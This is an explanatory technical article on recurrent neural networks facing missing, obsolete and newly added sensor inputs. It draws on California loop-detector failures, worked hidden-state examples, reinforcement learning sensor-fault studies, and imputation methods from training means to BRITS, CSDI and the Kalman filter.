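# Recurrent networks whose inputs arrive and vanish over time

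## What it means for inputs to arrive and vanish

A recurrent neural network is a model for sequential data. It processes one step at a time and carries a summary of the past, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers use these networks on hospital patients' vital signs, traffic counts, and readings from machines and vehicles. An input is one measured quantity, such as a heart rate or the count from one road sensor; much of the literature calls it a feature. Most recurrent networks are fixed-input networks, meaning that the first layer requires the same inputs, in the same order, at every step. In practice, the available inputs rarely stay the same, because sensors fail, recover and wear out, and maintenance crews add sensors that did not exist when engineers designed the model.

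Sensors on California's freeways commonly stop working and later recover. In the mid-2000s the state's transport department, Caltrans, had about 25,000 sensors on its roads, most of them wire loops in the pavement. Every 30 seconds, each one recorded the number of passing vehicles and the share of time a vehicle was above it. Rajagopal and Varaiya (2007), in *Health of California’s Loop Detector System*, followed the sensors of three districts for 27 months. On a typical day in 2005, only 60% of the statewide network gave reliable measurements. In the San Francisco Bay Area, 24% of the sensors never worked during the study. Most sensors in the three districts failed and recovered more than once without any repair.

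Things have improved since, though slowly. Caltrans' *C1 Loop Detector Reader* (2021) put the unusable share of roadside detection data at about 30%. Caltrans' *2025/26 Performance Benchmark Report* (2026) rated 80% of the department's traffic-management units as in good condition at the end of 2025, against a target of 90%. (That figure takes in signs, cameras and traffic signals as well as detectors, and it depends partly on age, so it is not a like-for-like comparison.)

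The table below shows invented vehicle counts for a stretch of such a freeway over five time steps. A dash means that no reading came in.

| Detector | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left lane | 11 | 12 | – | 10 | 13 | One packet went astray (missing data) |
| B, middle lane | 9 | 10 | 9 | – | – | Roadworks cut the loop for good (obsolete feature) |
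| C, on-ramp | – | – | 4 | 5 | 4 | On the plans from the start, but connected late (missing feature) |
| D, new radar | – | – | – | 7 | 6 | Nobody had announced it (sudden feature) |
| E, right lane | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Stuck at 10 from step 2 onwards |
| Inputs received | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | The columns arrive one at a time (streaming data) |
| Different inputs seen so far | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Nobody can say where this count will end (unknown total) |

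Steps 2 and 3 both bring three numbers, but not from the same three detectors.

### What a recurrent network does with its inputs

In its simplest form, as Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, write it, a recurrent network computes

$$h_t = g(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the list of inputs at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $U$ are tables of learned weights, and $g$ is a function that keeps the result within bounds. $W$ has one column for each input. If the designers planned for detectors A, B, C and E, then $W$ has four columns and there is nowhere to put a reading from D. For A at step 3 there is a column but no reading, and the multiplication still needs a number.

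This simple network overwrites its whole hidden state at every step, and it is hard to train on sequences where something early matters much later. Two designs with gates largely took its place. A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that controls how much of something passes through. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has two of them. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, give equations for it that are equivalent to

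$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$
$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$
$$\tilde{h}_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b)$$
$$h_t = h_{t-1} + z_t \odot (\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1})$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\odot$ multiplies two lists element by element, and each $b$ is a learned constant. The third line produces a candidate for the new hidden state. The update gate $z_t$ mixes this candidate with the old state. Where $z_t$ is 0.1, the unit keeps nine tenths of the old value. When the reset gate $r_t$ is close to 0, the unit computes the candidate as if the sequence had just begun.

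The long short-term memory unit, or LSTM, is older and keeps a separate memory cell, $c_t$, alongside the hidden state. *A comparison of LSTM and GRU networks for learning symbolic sequences* (2021) uses the plain version, which in the same notation reads

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
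$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory is passed to the hidden state. Some versions, including the one Chung and colleagues tested, also feed the memory cell into the gates. On speech recordings, their gated networks clearly outperformed simple recurrent networks, but the researchers could not determine whether the GRU or the LSTM was better.

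The inputs $x_t$ enter three of the GRU's equations and four of the LSTM's, most of which compute gates. So a bad or absent reading changes what the network keeps from the past as well as what it adds, and the hidden state carries the error forward. Che and colleagues state that the standard GRU equations assume no variable is missing.

### Different losses under one name

People use "missing input" for several situations that call for different remedies. A detector may lose one reading and carry on, or it may stop reporting permanently. The two cases look the same when the first reading goes missing, and in a network like California's, where sensors often recover on their own, it may take a long time to be confident which one it is.

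Sensors can also be added. The designers can reserve a column for C because they know it is coming, but they can't reserve one for D, which they don't expect. California's traffic archive, PeMS, dealt with sensors like D by discarding any packet whose identifier was not in its table of known sensors, which threw away good data.

Sometimes all the inputs of one kind, or modality, disappear at once. The intensive-care records that Che and colleagues extracted from one hospital database held 99 series in four modalities: fluids into the patient, fluids out, laboratory results and prescriptions. If the laboratory's feed goes down, every test result vanishes, including those that might have substituted for one another. Bedside measurements can also stop together. *Impute With Confidence* (2025) simulates a pattern from real intensive-care series, in which several or all variables are missing for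 a block of time because a sensor has come loose or staff have taken the patient to a procedure.

Detector E reports a value at every step, but its values are wrong from step 3 at the latest, unless traffic in the right lane is improbably steady.

The labels in the table come from Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Aux-Drop*, who coined the term "haphazard inputs" for a stream whose set of inputs varies from step to step, with no advance information about what will come. They list six characteristics:

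- Streaming data: readings arrive in sequence, and the model deals with each as it comes.
- Missing data: an input that the model already has fails to arrive at some step.
- Missing features: an input is absent at the start, but the designers know that it will come.
- Sudden features: an input turns up that nobody knew about.
- Obsolete features: an input stops and never returns.
- Unknown total: at no point does anyone know how many inputs there will be.

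The names "missing data" and "missing features" are easy to confuse; A is an example of one and C of the other. *Online Learning under Haphazard Input Conditions* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2024) adds that nothing marks the moment when an input becomes obsolete. *packetLSTM* (Agarwal, Naidu and colleagues, 2024) describes a practical consequence of this. It distinguishes the inputs present at a step from all the inputs seen so far, and in practice the larger set only grows, because nobody can safely remove an input from it.

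Of the six, the unknown total follows from the other kinds of change, and streaming describes how the data arrive rather than which inputs are present. None of the six describes detector E. *Aux-Drop* mentions "malfunctioning sensors", but as a reason for data to be absent. Its method also relies on at least one input that is always available, and E is the only detector in the table that qualifies.

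### Declared and silent failure

A failure is declared when the system has some signal that a sensor is lost, and silent when the system keeps receiving wrong values that look like readings. A, B and E all fail, but only E fails silently.

The Californian archive, PeMS, had to deal with both. Every midnight it sorted each detector into one of ten states. Several, such as "Line Down", "Controller Down" and "No Data", were declared failures. In others the detector was still sending data, but it had stuck at one value, returned too many zeros, or showed its patch of road as occupied more than 70% of the time in too many samples. A working detector sends 2,880 samples a day, so a model running live could have taken in most of a day's false readings before the midnight check. The tests caught only values that looked odd and did not measure accuracy. Rajagopal and Varaiya expected the detector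 network to look significantly worse if accuracy were measured.

### Why values go missing

Statisticians classify missing values by why they are missing. The mask $M$ is a list of ones and zeros that records which inputs arrived; for detectors A to E at step 3, it is 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. $X$ is the complete data, including the values that nobody recorded. The definitions below follow *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2025).

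Values are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the mask is independent of the data, so that $P(M \mid X) = P(M)$. An example would be a phone line that drops packets at the same rate in light and heavy traffic.

Values are missing at random (MAR) if the mask depends only on observed values: $P(M \mid X) = P(M \mid X_{\text{obs}})$. The name is misleading, since the gaps can follow a strong pattern. *Label-Guided Imputation via Forest-Based Proximities for Improved Time Series Classification* (2025) gives the example of heart-rate readings that go missing more often when a person is inactive, while an accelerometer records the inactivity.

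Inputs are missing not at random (MNAR) when their chance of being missing depends on the missing values themselves, even after accounting for everything observed. For example, a sensor may cut out at extreme readings. *Multivariate Time Series Data Imputation via Distributionally Robust Regularization* (2026) simulates MNAR by making a value more likely to go missing the further it is from the average. Under its formula, a value two standard deviations out is only about twice as likely to go missing as an average one, which is mild compared with a saturated sensor that may lose everything beyond its limit.

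Fan regards MCAR as a strong assumption that real data rarely meet. Fan also credits the statistician Donald Rubin with showing in 1976 that likelihood-based analysis can ignore the cause of the gaps only if the data are MAR. The data alone cannot show whether they are MAR or MNAR, because the evidence would be in the missing values. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) notes that MCAR and MAR are often called "ignorable". The term refers to statistical inference, but a deployed network that needs A's count at step 3 still lacks it whatever the cause.

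### Learning as the data arrive

How much a new input can help depends on when the model learns. In offline learning, engineers train a network on a stored data set, usually in many passes, then freeze its weights before using it. In online learning, the model takes one example at a time. It receives $x_t$ and predicts $\hat{y}_t$. It then receives the true answer $y_t$ and adjusts its weights to reduce the error before the next example. Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Haphazard Inputs as Images in Online Learning*, warn that such a model can become unstable if the new data are noisy or unrepresentative.

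An online learner can start learning from detector D at step 4 if its design has room for D, whereas someone has to retrain a frozen network. But online learning needs the true answer soon after each prediction. That answer arrives within minutes for a traffic forecast but may take weeks for a prediction that a patient will die in hospital, and most medical models learn offline.

### An old problem, and five answers to it

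As early as 1995, Bengio and Gingras's *Recurrent Neural Networks for Missing or Asynchronous Data* proposed a recurrent network with links back into its own input units. When an input was missing, its unit started at that input's average value, and the network revised the value over about five passes. Training penalised only errors in the final output, so the filled-in value did not have to resemble the true one.

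Bengio and Gingras first tested recurrent networks on 226 audiology records with missing values, sorted into four classes. The best recurrent network misclassified under 4% of test cases, and the best ordinary network, with missing values replaced by averages, misclassified 13.8%. Each test set held 26 records, so these rates amount to about one mistake versus three or four per test set, averaged over ten trials. They then tested sequences in which some variables arrive less often than others, as when a financial model mixes daily prices with quarterly accounts. On artificial data with three of six inputs hidden at four steps out of five, the recurrent network again did better than a network that filled gaps with the last known value. But the data came from another recurrent network with the same kind of feedback links, which can only have helped, and Bengio and Gingras called the comparison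 preliminary. In both experiments the list of inputs was fixed and every missing value was marked as missing.

Researchers have since developed five main methods, which a system can combine. Imputation fills each gap with an estimate, so that a fixed-input network still gets its full list. Another method gives the network the mask as well, often with the time since each input last arrived, so that it can learn to treat stale or absent readings differently. Input dropout deletes whole inputs at random during training, so that the network learns to work without them. Some designs abandon the fixed list and switch parts of the network on and off, or add new parts, as inputs come and go. Engineers can also leave the main network unchanged, attach a monitor that detects when a sensor is lost, and switch to a fallback that does not need that sensor.

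## How a fixed-input recurrent network fails when an input disappears

When detector A sends nothing at step 3, the pipeline (the software that prepares readings for the network) has to put a substitute value in A's place. Most software marks a missing reading as "not a number", and any sum that includes this marker also becomes "not a number". Without a substitute, the marker would spread to the hidden state and make it useless at every later step until someone reset it.

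Zero is a common placeholder for a missing input. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* (2026) notes that some lost readings appear as zeros in the data sets drawn from PeMS, California's traffic archive. An empty road also produces a zero, so the value alone doesn't show whether a detector has failed.

Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. If A's weight is 0.5 and its usual count is 10, A normally contributes 5 to the sum. Setting A to zero removes that 5, but training set all the other weights with A's contribution present, so the unit responds as if traffic in the left lane had stopped.

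The harm from writing zero for a missing input depends on how the inputs are scaled. Many pipelines use z-score normalisation, which subtracts each input's training average and divides by its standard deviation. A zero written after that step represents an average reading, which is a milder error but still wrong at rush hour. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark of sensor failures, tested this substitution with the failure declared and only one input replaced, and found that it still degraded most of the models.

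### How the error outlasts the gap

Take a hidden state that consists of a single number, with the update

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t$$

A recurrent unit with the update $h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + 0.1x_t$ is roughly a GRU unit whose update gate stays at 0.1 and whose candidate is the input. If the input has been steady at 10 for a long time, $h$ is also 10. If the sensor then fails for five steps and the pipeline writes 0 for each missing reading, $h$ falls to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and finally 5.9.

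When the sensor comes back with a correct reading of 10, the state is still 4.1 too low. Each correct reading removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so the error takes 23 steps to fall below 0.4. In total, the five false readings make 27 consecutive states wrong by at least 0.4.

The pipeline has two simple alternatives. It can keep writing the last value, 10, until the sensor returns, or it can skip the update and leave $h$ unchanged. With a steady input, both keep the state at exactly 10.

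A rising input is harder to handle. Suppose $x$ has long been rising by 1 at each step and is at 20 when the sensor fails. This kind of state lags behind a rising input, here by 9, so $h$ is 11. During the five lost steps, the true input rises to 25, and an undisturbed state would have reached 16. In the table, a state counts as recovered once its error is below 0.4.

| What the pipeline does | Steady input: state after the gap (correct: 10) | Steps to recover | Rising input: state after the gap (correct: 16) | Steps to recover |
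|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes 0 | 5.9 | 23 | 6.5 | 31 |
| Holds the last value | 10 | 0 | 14.7 | 12 |
| Skips the update | 10 | 0 | 11 | 24 |

Holding the last value does best here only because the gap is short. After 20 lost steps on the same slope, the state would be 12.1 too low. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026) shows the same limit in a forecasting network, where its learned repair beat holding the last value by 9.4% when three quarters of the sensor's recent history was available and by 47.0% when the outage covered the whole window.

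Skipping a time step when inputs are missing can discard valid data. *Deep Bidirectional and Unidirectional LSTM Recurrent Neural Network* (2018), a study of traffic-speed forecasting, warned that filling gaps with zeros or another preset value would leave the results "highly biased". Its network instead skipped the step and passed the old memory cell on to the next one. This is sensible when all the inputs are missing at once, but if only detector A is missing, it also throws away the good readings from B and C. If the pipeline codes missing values as 0, which the study says is normal, the network also skips true readings of zero.

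In a real GRU or LSTM, the damage is harder to predict because the false zero also feeds into the gates. If a single zero raised the update gate from 0.1 to 0.5, the state in the example would drop from 10 to 5 in one step, a larger drop than five zeros caused with the gate fixed. But a zero that closed the gate would leave the state almost unchanged.

Some tasks also require a state that doesn't decay. To track a vehicle's position from its velocity, a network has to add up every velocity it receives, so the 0.9 in the example becomes 1 and an error doesn't fade. Dayton, Rengaswami and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Navigation Learning Using Recurrent Networks*, trained GRUs to do this on curved surfaces, including a model of a mountain in New Mexico. They then replaced the velocity at step 10 of 100 with zero. The error spiked at that step in every model, including a baseline that only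 added up the velocities, but the GRUs stayed more accurate than the baseline afterwards. Each velocity in this test was random and independent of the one before, so holding the last value would not have helped.

An experiment on fusion data allows a rough check of the worked example. In *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, Gupta (2026) trained an LSTM on records from MAST, a British fusion device, without simulating any failures. The LSTM received a 150-millisecond window of 18 signals, resampled to 600 steps, and predicted the plasma current 100 milliseconds later. Gupta then replaced part of the window with zeros in all the signals at once. Zeroing the first 60% of the window left the error unchanged, but zeroing the last 10% raised it by 212%. Longer gaps at the end raised it no further.

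When the pipeline held the last reading over the final tenth of the window, the LSTM's error rose by only 1.7%, so nearly all the damage had come from the zeros rather than the missing information. This suggests that, at least for short gaps, the last few steps can be replaced, contrary to Gupta's conclusion. With a fifth of the window missing, holding the last value still left a 15% increase in error, and it helped less as the gap grew. Average values were no safer than zeros. Over the last half of the window they gave an error of 1.88, against 1.55 for zeros, on a scale where always predicting the mean scores 1.

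The plateau at 212% also fits the example. A tenth of the window is 60 steps, and 60 consecutive zeros would shrink $h$ from 10 to about 0.02, leaving almost nothing to erase. The harmless early gap is weaker evidence, because Gupta thinks the start of the window carries little information. Gupta also trained each model only once.

### Why some losses do more harm than others

**One dominant input.** Training leads a network to rely on whatever predicts best, even if that is a single sensor. When Gupta removed the measurement of plasma current, the LSTM's error rose by 140%. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable, because plasma current was also the quantity being predicted. But the network still received signals from magnetic coils around the plasma, from which physicists can calculate the current. Gupta reports that the operators of another fusion device, Alcator C-Mod, did this after their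 main current sensor failed, and that their disruption predictions did not get worse. Training did not require the LSTM to learn this calculation, because every training example included the direct measurement.

By contrast, two other instruments, which measure the plasma's density and the light it gives off, were absent for about 15% of a typical record, and removing them raised the error by less than 20% in every model. Gupta's explanation is that the networks had learned to treat them as optional.

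Some inputs are useful only together. If an upstream detector counts 50 vehicles and a downstream one counts 48, the difference shows that two more vehicles are now on the road between them, which neither count could show alone. If the downstream detector fails and the pipeline writes 0, the difference jumps to 50, as if the road were completely blocked. Filling in an average value of 40 would still turn two vehicles into ten. In both cases, the upstream detector's correct count becomes misleading. Such errors can also worsen the forecasts for working sensors. Under heavy failure, the network in *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* lost the whole benefit of combining its sensors at two of three forecast horizons.

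Values substituted for missing inputs can also distort the averages and standard deviations that the pipeline uses to normalise its data. *Graph Markov Network for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Data* (2019) reports that 8.11% of values are missing from METR-LA, a standard data set from Los Angeles, and 0.003% from PEMS-BAY, which covers the San Francisco Bay Area. If speeds average 60 miles per hour with a standard deviation of 10, recording 8.11% of them as zeros lowers the average to 55 and raises the standard deviation to 19. A slowdown of 20 miles per hour is then about one standard deviation instead of two, so the same congestion changes the network's input by about half as much. Because missing speeds were stored as zeros, *Graph Convolutional Networks for Traffic Forecasting with Missing Values* (2022) replaced z-scores with each speed divided by the highest speed in the training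 set, which zeros don't change.

Some pipelines keep updating their averages while the system runs. The equation in the worked example is a common formula for a running average, so five zeros would pull such an average from 10 to 5.9. When the sensor recovers, its normal reading of 10 appears to be 4.1 above average. The network then has both a wrong hidden state and a wrongly scaled input. The pipeline can leave substitute values out of its averages, but only if the failure was declared.

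**A new input has no weights.** Engineers can add a column for detector D to each matrix that multiplies the inputs. In an LSTM layer of 128 units, which has four such matrices, this adds 512 weights. If they all start at zero, D has no effect on the network. If they start at random values, D adds noise to every gate until training corrects them, and a frozen network gets no more training. Feeding D into the column for detector B, which the roadworks destroyed, would apply weights fitted to a different sensor in a different place.

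### Early evidence from control

When a program controls a machine using sensor readings, a bad reading leads to a bad action, which changes what the sensors measure next. Three studies from 2018 to 2020 tested this in simulation with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Two of them used networks with no memory, so they are only indirectly relevant to recurrent networks.

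Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, compared two drivers in a car-racing simulator. One was a neural network with three layers of 600 units and, as far as they describe it, no recurrence. The other was a short program that a search algorithm wrote by imitating the network. With all sensors working, the network was faster, lapping the easier track in 54 seconds against the program's 62.

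The researchers then made two sensors unreliable: engine speed (not the speed of the car) and the car's position across the track. At each moment a sensor returned either its correct reading or a null. These are the distances that each driver covered before crashing:

| Track | Chance of blocking | Neural network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 17 m | 200 m |
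| Aalborg | 50% | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Aalborg | 90% | 20 m | 287 m |

Verma and colleagues chose these sensors because the program depended on them, which makes the program's lead more impressive. But the program may have lasted longer because it could use its five latest observations, or because it steered much more gently. The study shows how badly a network trained without missing readings can fail, but it can't show whether a recurrent network would have done better.

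Wang, He and Tan (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs with Incomplete and Noisy Observations*, tested recurrent networks on eight simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. They removed each reading with a probability of up to 30%. Replacing a missing reading with the last one received worked poorly as more readings were lost, and the researchers call it untrustworthy in a fast-changing system. Two LSTM controllers did much worse than the researchers' own method, which estimated the machine's true state from past readings and actions, even though the LSTMs had ten times as many training steps. The researchers attribute this partly to a hidden state that becomes unstable when inputs are missing or corrupted. That is plausible, but they did not measure the hidden state.

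In one task, balancing a double pendulum, every method did badly when many readings were missing. The researchers suspect that each of the task's few inputs was critical, so the remaining inputs could not make up for a missing one.

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) compared stuck sensors, which repeated their last value, with dropped sensors, which returned zero. It varied the chance of a fault from 0 to 70% and its length from 0 to 50 steps, in four tasks that ranged from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. The controllers had three layers and no recurrence, and they trained with the faults present.

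Both faults seriously reduced performance. At low levels, stuck sensors did less harm than dropped ones, although Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that the underlying information is the same in both cases. The worked example would predict this for short gaps, and it holds here even though there is no hidden state to damage. One controller's walking score fell from 983 to 514 in the "easy" combined test, but that test also added delays, noise, useless extra inputs and changes to the simulated body, so the drop does not measure the effect of sensor loss alone.

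The researchers suggested that recurrent models could help with faulty sensors, but left inputs added after training to later work. More recently, *Real-time optimal control with shallow recurrent decoder networks* (2026) used an LSTM to forecast sensor values whenever readings are unavailable. If the outage lasts several steps, the LSTM bases each new forecast on its own earlier ones.

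## The case for filling in missing inputs

Forecasting a sensor's readings while it is silent is one form of imputation. Filling the gaps first and then applying an ordinary model is by far the most common practice, according to Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* The argument for it is mostly practical. A hospital or a traffic agency may have spent years testing a network that needs a complete list of inputs, and imputation lets it keep that network. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, give the same reason: imputation adapts existing pipelines and software to missing data. Engineers put a repair step in front of the network, test it by hiding readings that did arrive, and replace it when a better one comes along. (Latent Channel Completion is a variant that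 repairs the network's internal representations instead.)

The repair step only works for declared failures because it requires the missing values to be identified. It also can't help with an unannounced sensor such as detector D.

### From averages to diffusion models

The simplest method is to replace each missing value with that input's training mean. If detector A averaged 10 vehicles in training, every missing reading from A becomes 10. Carrying the last value forward works well for short gaps, as in the earlier worked example. Neither method uses the other inputs.

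Regression does. Suppose detectors A and B average 10 and 9 vehicles, both with a standard deviation of 3, and their counts have a correlation of 0.8. If A is silent while B counts 12, the estimate for A is

$$10 + 0.8 \times \tfrac{3}{3} \times (12 - 9) = 12.4$$

When several inputs have gaps, a popular method called MICE (multivariate imputation by chained equations) fills them with rough values, then re-estimates each input in turn from all the others. Josse and colleagues point out that the computation such methods require grows at least with the square of the number of inputs, and that many software packages fill a whole stored table at once without keeping a fitted model that could fill one new row. The lack of a fitted model is a problem for a live network, which receives only one new row at a time.

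Cao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *BRITS*, used a recurrent network as the imputer. At each step it computes

$$\hat{x}_t = W_x h_{t-1} + b_x$$
$$x^c_t = m_t \odot x_t + (1 - m_t) \odot \hat{x}_t$$
$$\hat{z}_t = W_z x^c_t + b_z$$
$$\hat{c}_t = \beta_t \odot \hat{z}_t + (1 - \beta_t) \odot \hat{x}_t$$

The first line estimates every input from the hidden state, which summarizes the past. The second uses those estimates only where the mask $m_t$ shows that no reading arrived. The third estimates each input from the others at the same step, and $W_z$ has zeros on its diagonal so that no input is used to estimate itself. The last line blends the two estimates, with weights $\beta_t$ that depend on the mask and on how long each input has been missing. The blend replaces the missing values before the network updates its hidden state.

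The true values inside a gap are unknown, so training penalises errors only where a reading exists. If steps 5 to 7 are missing, their estimates affect the prediction for step 8, and the error at step 8 is used to correct them. A second network runs backwards from the end of the sequence, so the reading at step 4 also helps correct the estimate for step 5. Training also penalises disagreement between the two directions, and the final fill is their average.

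Cao and colleagues compared methods on hourly air-pollution readings from Beijing, intensive-care records, and position sensors worn on the body. The table gives the average absolute error of the filled-in values. The first column is in the original units and the other two are on a normalised scale.

| Method | Air pollution | Intensive care | Body sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 55.51 | 0.720 | 0.767 |
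| MICE | 27.42 | 0.634 | 0.477 |
| Kalman smoothing | 19.58 | 0.390 | 0.363 |
| BRITS, forward direction only | 12.19 | 0.300 | 0.248 |
| BRITS | 11.56 | 0.281 | 0.219 |

The forward-only row matters most for a live system, which has no readings from after the gap. Its error is only 5% to 13% higher than the full method's. But *Imputing Missing Data in Longitudinal Life-Logging Athlete Data* (2026) notes that BRITS needs a substantial amount of data and more computing than MICE.

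Diffusion imputation takes the most effort. In the version that Tashiro, Song and colleagues (2021) introduced in *CSDI*, each gap starts out as random noise, and a network removes a little of the noise in each of 50 rounds, using the observed readings as a guide. To train it, the researchers hid some of the observed values, $x_0$, and mixed them with noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_s = \sqrt{\alpha_s}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_s}\, \epsilon$$

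Here $s$ counts rounds of noise, not time steps, and $\alpha_s$ shrinks as $s$ grows. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_s$ and the visible values. Each run starts from different noise, so 100 runs give 100 plausible fills for the same gap. Tashiro and colleagues used the median when they needed a single value. On intensive-care records with 10% of the readings hidden, the median's error was 0.217, compared with 0.284 for BRITS. With 90% hidden, the errors were closer, at 0.481 and 0.517.

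CSDI is slow. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Discretizing Continuous Time Series for Imputation with Masked Diffusion Training* that the larger version of CSDI took 895 seconds to fill a test set that BRITS filled in 5. But their own model, which marks each gap with a special symbol and predicts the missing value directly, was more accurate than CSDI, and its small version took 4 seconds. This suggests that accurate imputation doesn't have to be slow.

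### An exact solution for linear systems

Some systems don't need a trained imputer. If each new state is a linear function of the previous state plus Gaussian noise, each reading is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise, and engineers know all the coefficients and noise levels, they can use the Kalman filter. This algorithm from 1960 computes the exact probability distribution of the current state given every reading so far.

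Take a traffic level $x_t$ that drifts at random, $x_t = x_{t-1} + w_t$, and a detector that reports $y_t = x_t + v_t$. Let the drift $w_t$ have a variance of 2 and the measurement noise $v_t$ a variance of 4. The filter keeps an estimate $\hat{x}$ and the variance $P$ of its error. At every step it first predicts:

$$\hat{x}^-_t = \hat{x}_{t-1}, \qquad P^-_t = P_{t-1} + 2$$

When a reading arrives, it corrects the prediction:

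$$K_t = \frac{P^-_t}{P^-_t + 4}, \qquad \hat{x}_t = \hat{x}^-_t + K_t (y_t - \hat{x}^-_t), \qquad P_t = (1 - K_t) P^-_t$$

With regular readings, the weight $K$ settles at 0.5 and the variance at 2. When a reading is missing, the filter skips the correction and keeps the prediction, so the variance grows by 2 each time.

| Step | Reading | Weight $K$ | Estimate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 10 | 2 |
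| 2 | – | – | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | – | – | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | – | – | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 17 | 0.71 | 15 | 2.9 |

The recurrent unit in the earlier worked example, $h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + 0.1x_t$, could also skip its update during a gap, but it would then give the first new reading the same weight of 0.1 as any other. The Kalman filter raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.71 because three lost steps have made its estimate less certain. A GRU's update gate could learn to do something similar if the network has information about the length of the gap.

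The filter extends easily to inputs with a trend and to multiple detectors. For a rising input, the state can hold a slope as well as a level, so the predictions keep rising through the gap. If only one of several detectors gives no reading, the filter corrects its estimate using the others.

Real traffic isn't linear, though, and the answer is exact only if the gaps are ignorable. If a detector tends to cut out in heavy traffic, its missing readings are evidence of heavy traffic that the standard filter doesn't use. Still, Kalman smoothing, which adds a backward pass, came closer to BRITS in performance than MICE did in all three of Cao and colleagues' tests.

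### Why the theory favours retraining

Le Morvan and colleagues asked how good a prediction from filled-in data can be. Their yardstick is the best possible prediction, meaning the average outcome $Y$ given the observed inputs and the mask:

$$\tilde{f}^{*} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid X_{\text{obs}}, M\,]$$

They proved that, for almost all imputation functions, a sufficiently powerful learner trained on the filled data reaches this optimum as the amount of data grows. The result holds whatever the reason for the gaps, including when values are missing not at random (MNAR), and even when the gaps are simply filled with a constant.

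The idea behind the proof is fairly simple. Suppose there are two continuous inputs, and the pipeline writes 7 whenever the second is missing. All the filled records then lie on one line, and a real reading of exactly 7 almost never occurs. The learner can treat that line as a separate case and fit the right answer there, so the 7 ends up working as a code for "missing". (Whole-number vehicle counts break the assumption of continuous inputs, since a real count can easily be 7.)

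The theorem requires that the learner can fit any relationship given enough data, has unlimited data, and trains on records filled in the same way as those it will later be used on. Each combination of missing inputs may be a separate case, and $d$ inputs have $2^d$ combinations. If a window of five detectors over twelve steps counts as 60 inputs, there are more than a billion billion cases.

A frozen model fails the last condition. It trained on complete data, so it has never learned a separate answer for filled records and treats the 7 as a real count. Josse and colleagues illustrate the resulting error with an input spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an outcome equal to its square, plus noise. When the input is missing, the most accurate fill is 0.5, and the frozen model predicts 1/4. The average of the squares is 1/3, so the prediction is wrong even with the best fill.

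Le Morvan and colleagues worked out when this error is small. It disappears if the model is linear. Otherwise it stays small if the model's function curves little over the plausible range of the missing value, or if the other inputs narrow that range. They also ran simulations with 50 inputs and half the values missing, feeding perfect conditional averages into the true complete-data function. The predictions were close to the best possible except where the function had sharp changes and the inputs were weakly correlated. This helps people who want to keep a trained network, but they need a good imputer, because the network can't learn to compensate for poor imputations unless it is retrained.

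### What better imputation is worth

Real data sets are finite, so a better imputer might still help a retrained model. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for Prediction*, measured how much. They took 19 tabular data sets, deleted 20% or 50% of the values completely at random, and filled the gaps with four imputers ranging from the training mean to random forests. They then trained three models on the filled data: a simple neural network, SAINT (a transformer for tables), and XGBoost (which builds decision trees). They scored both the fills and the predictions by $R^2$, the share of variation explained, where 1 is perfect.

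Raising the $R^2$ of the imputation by 0.1 typically raised the $R^2$ of the prediction by 0.01 or less. With half the values missing, switching from the worst imputer to the best raised XGBoost's $R^2$ by about 0.0075. These results are for values deleted at random, which Le Morvan and Varoquaux chose because it is the easiest case for imputation. When they made larger values more likely to disappear, the benefit shrank further, and without the mask, better imputation made XGBoost and SAINT slightly worse on average. This is probably because a model can still recognise a mean fill but cannot tell a realistic one from an observed value.

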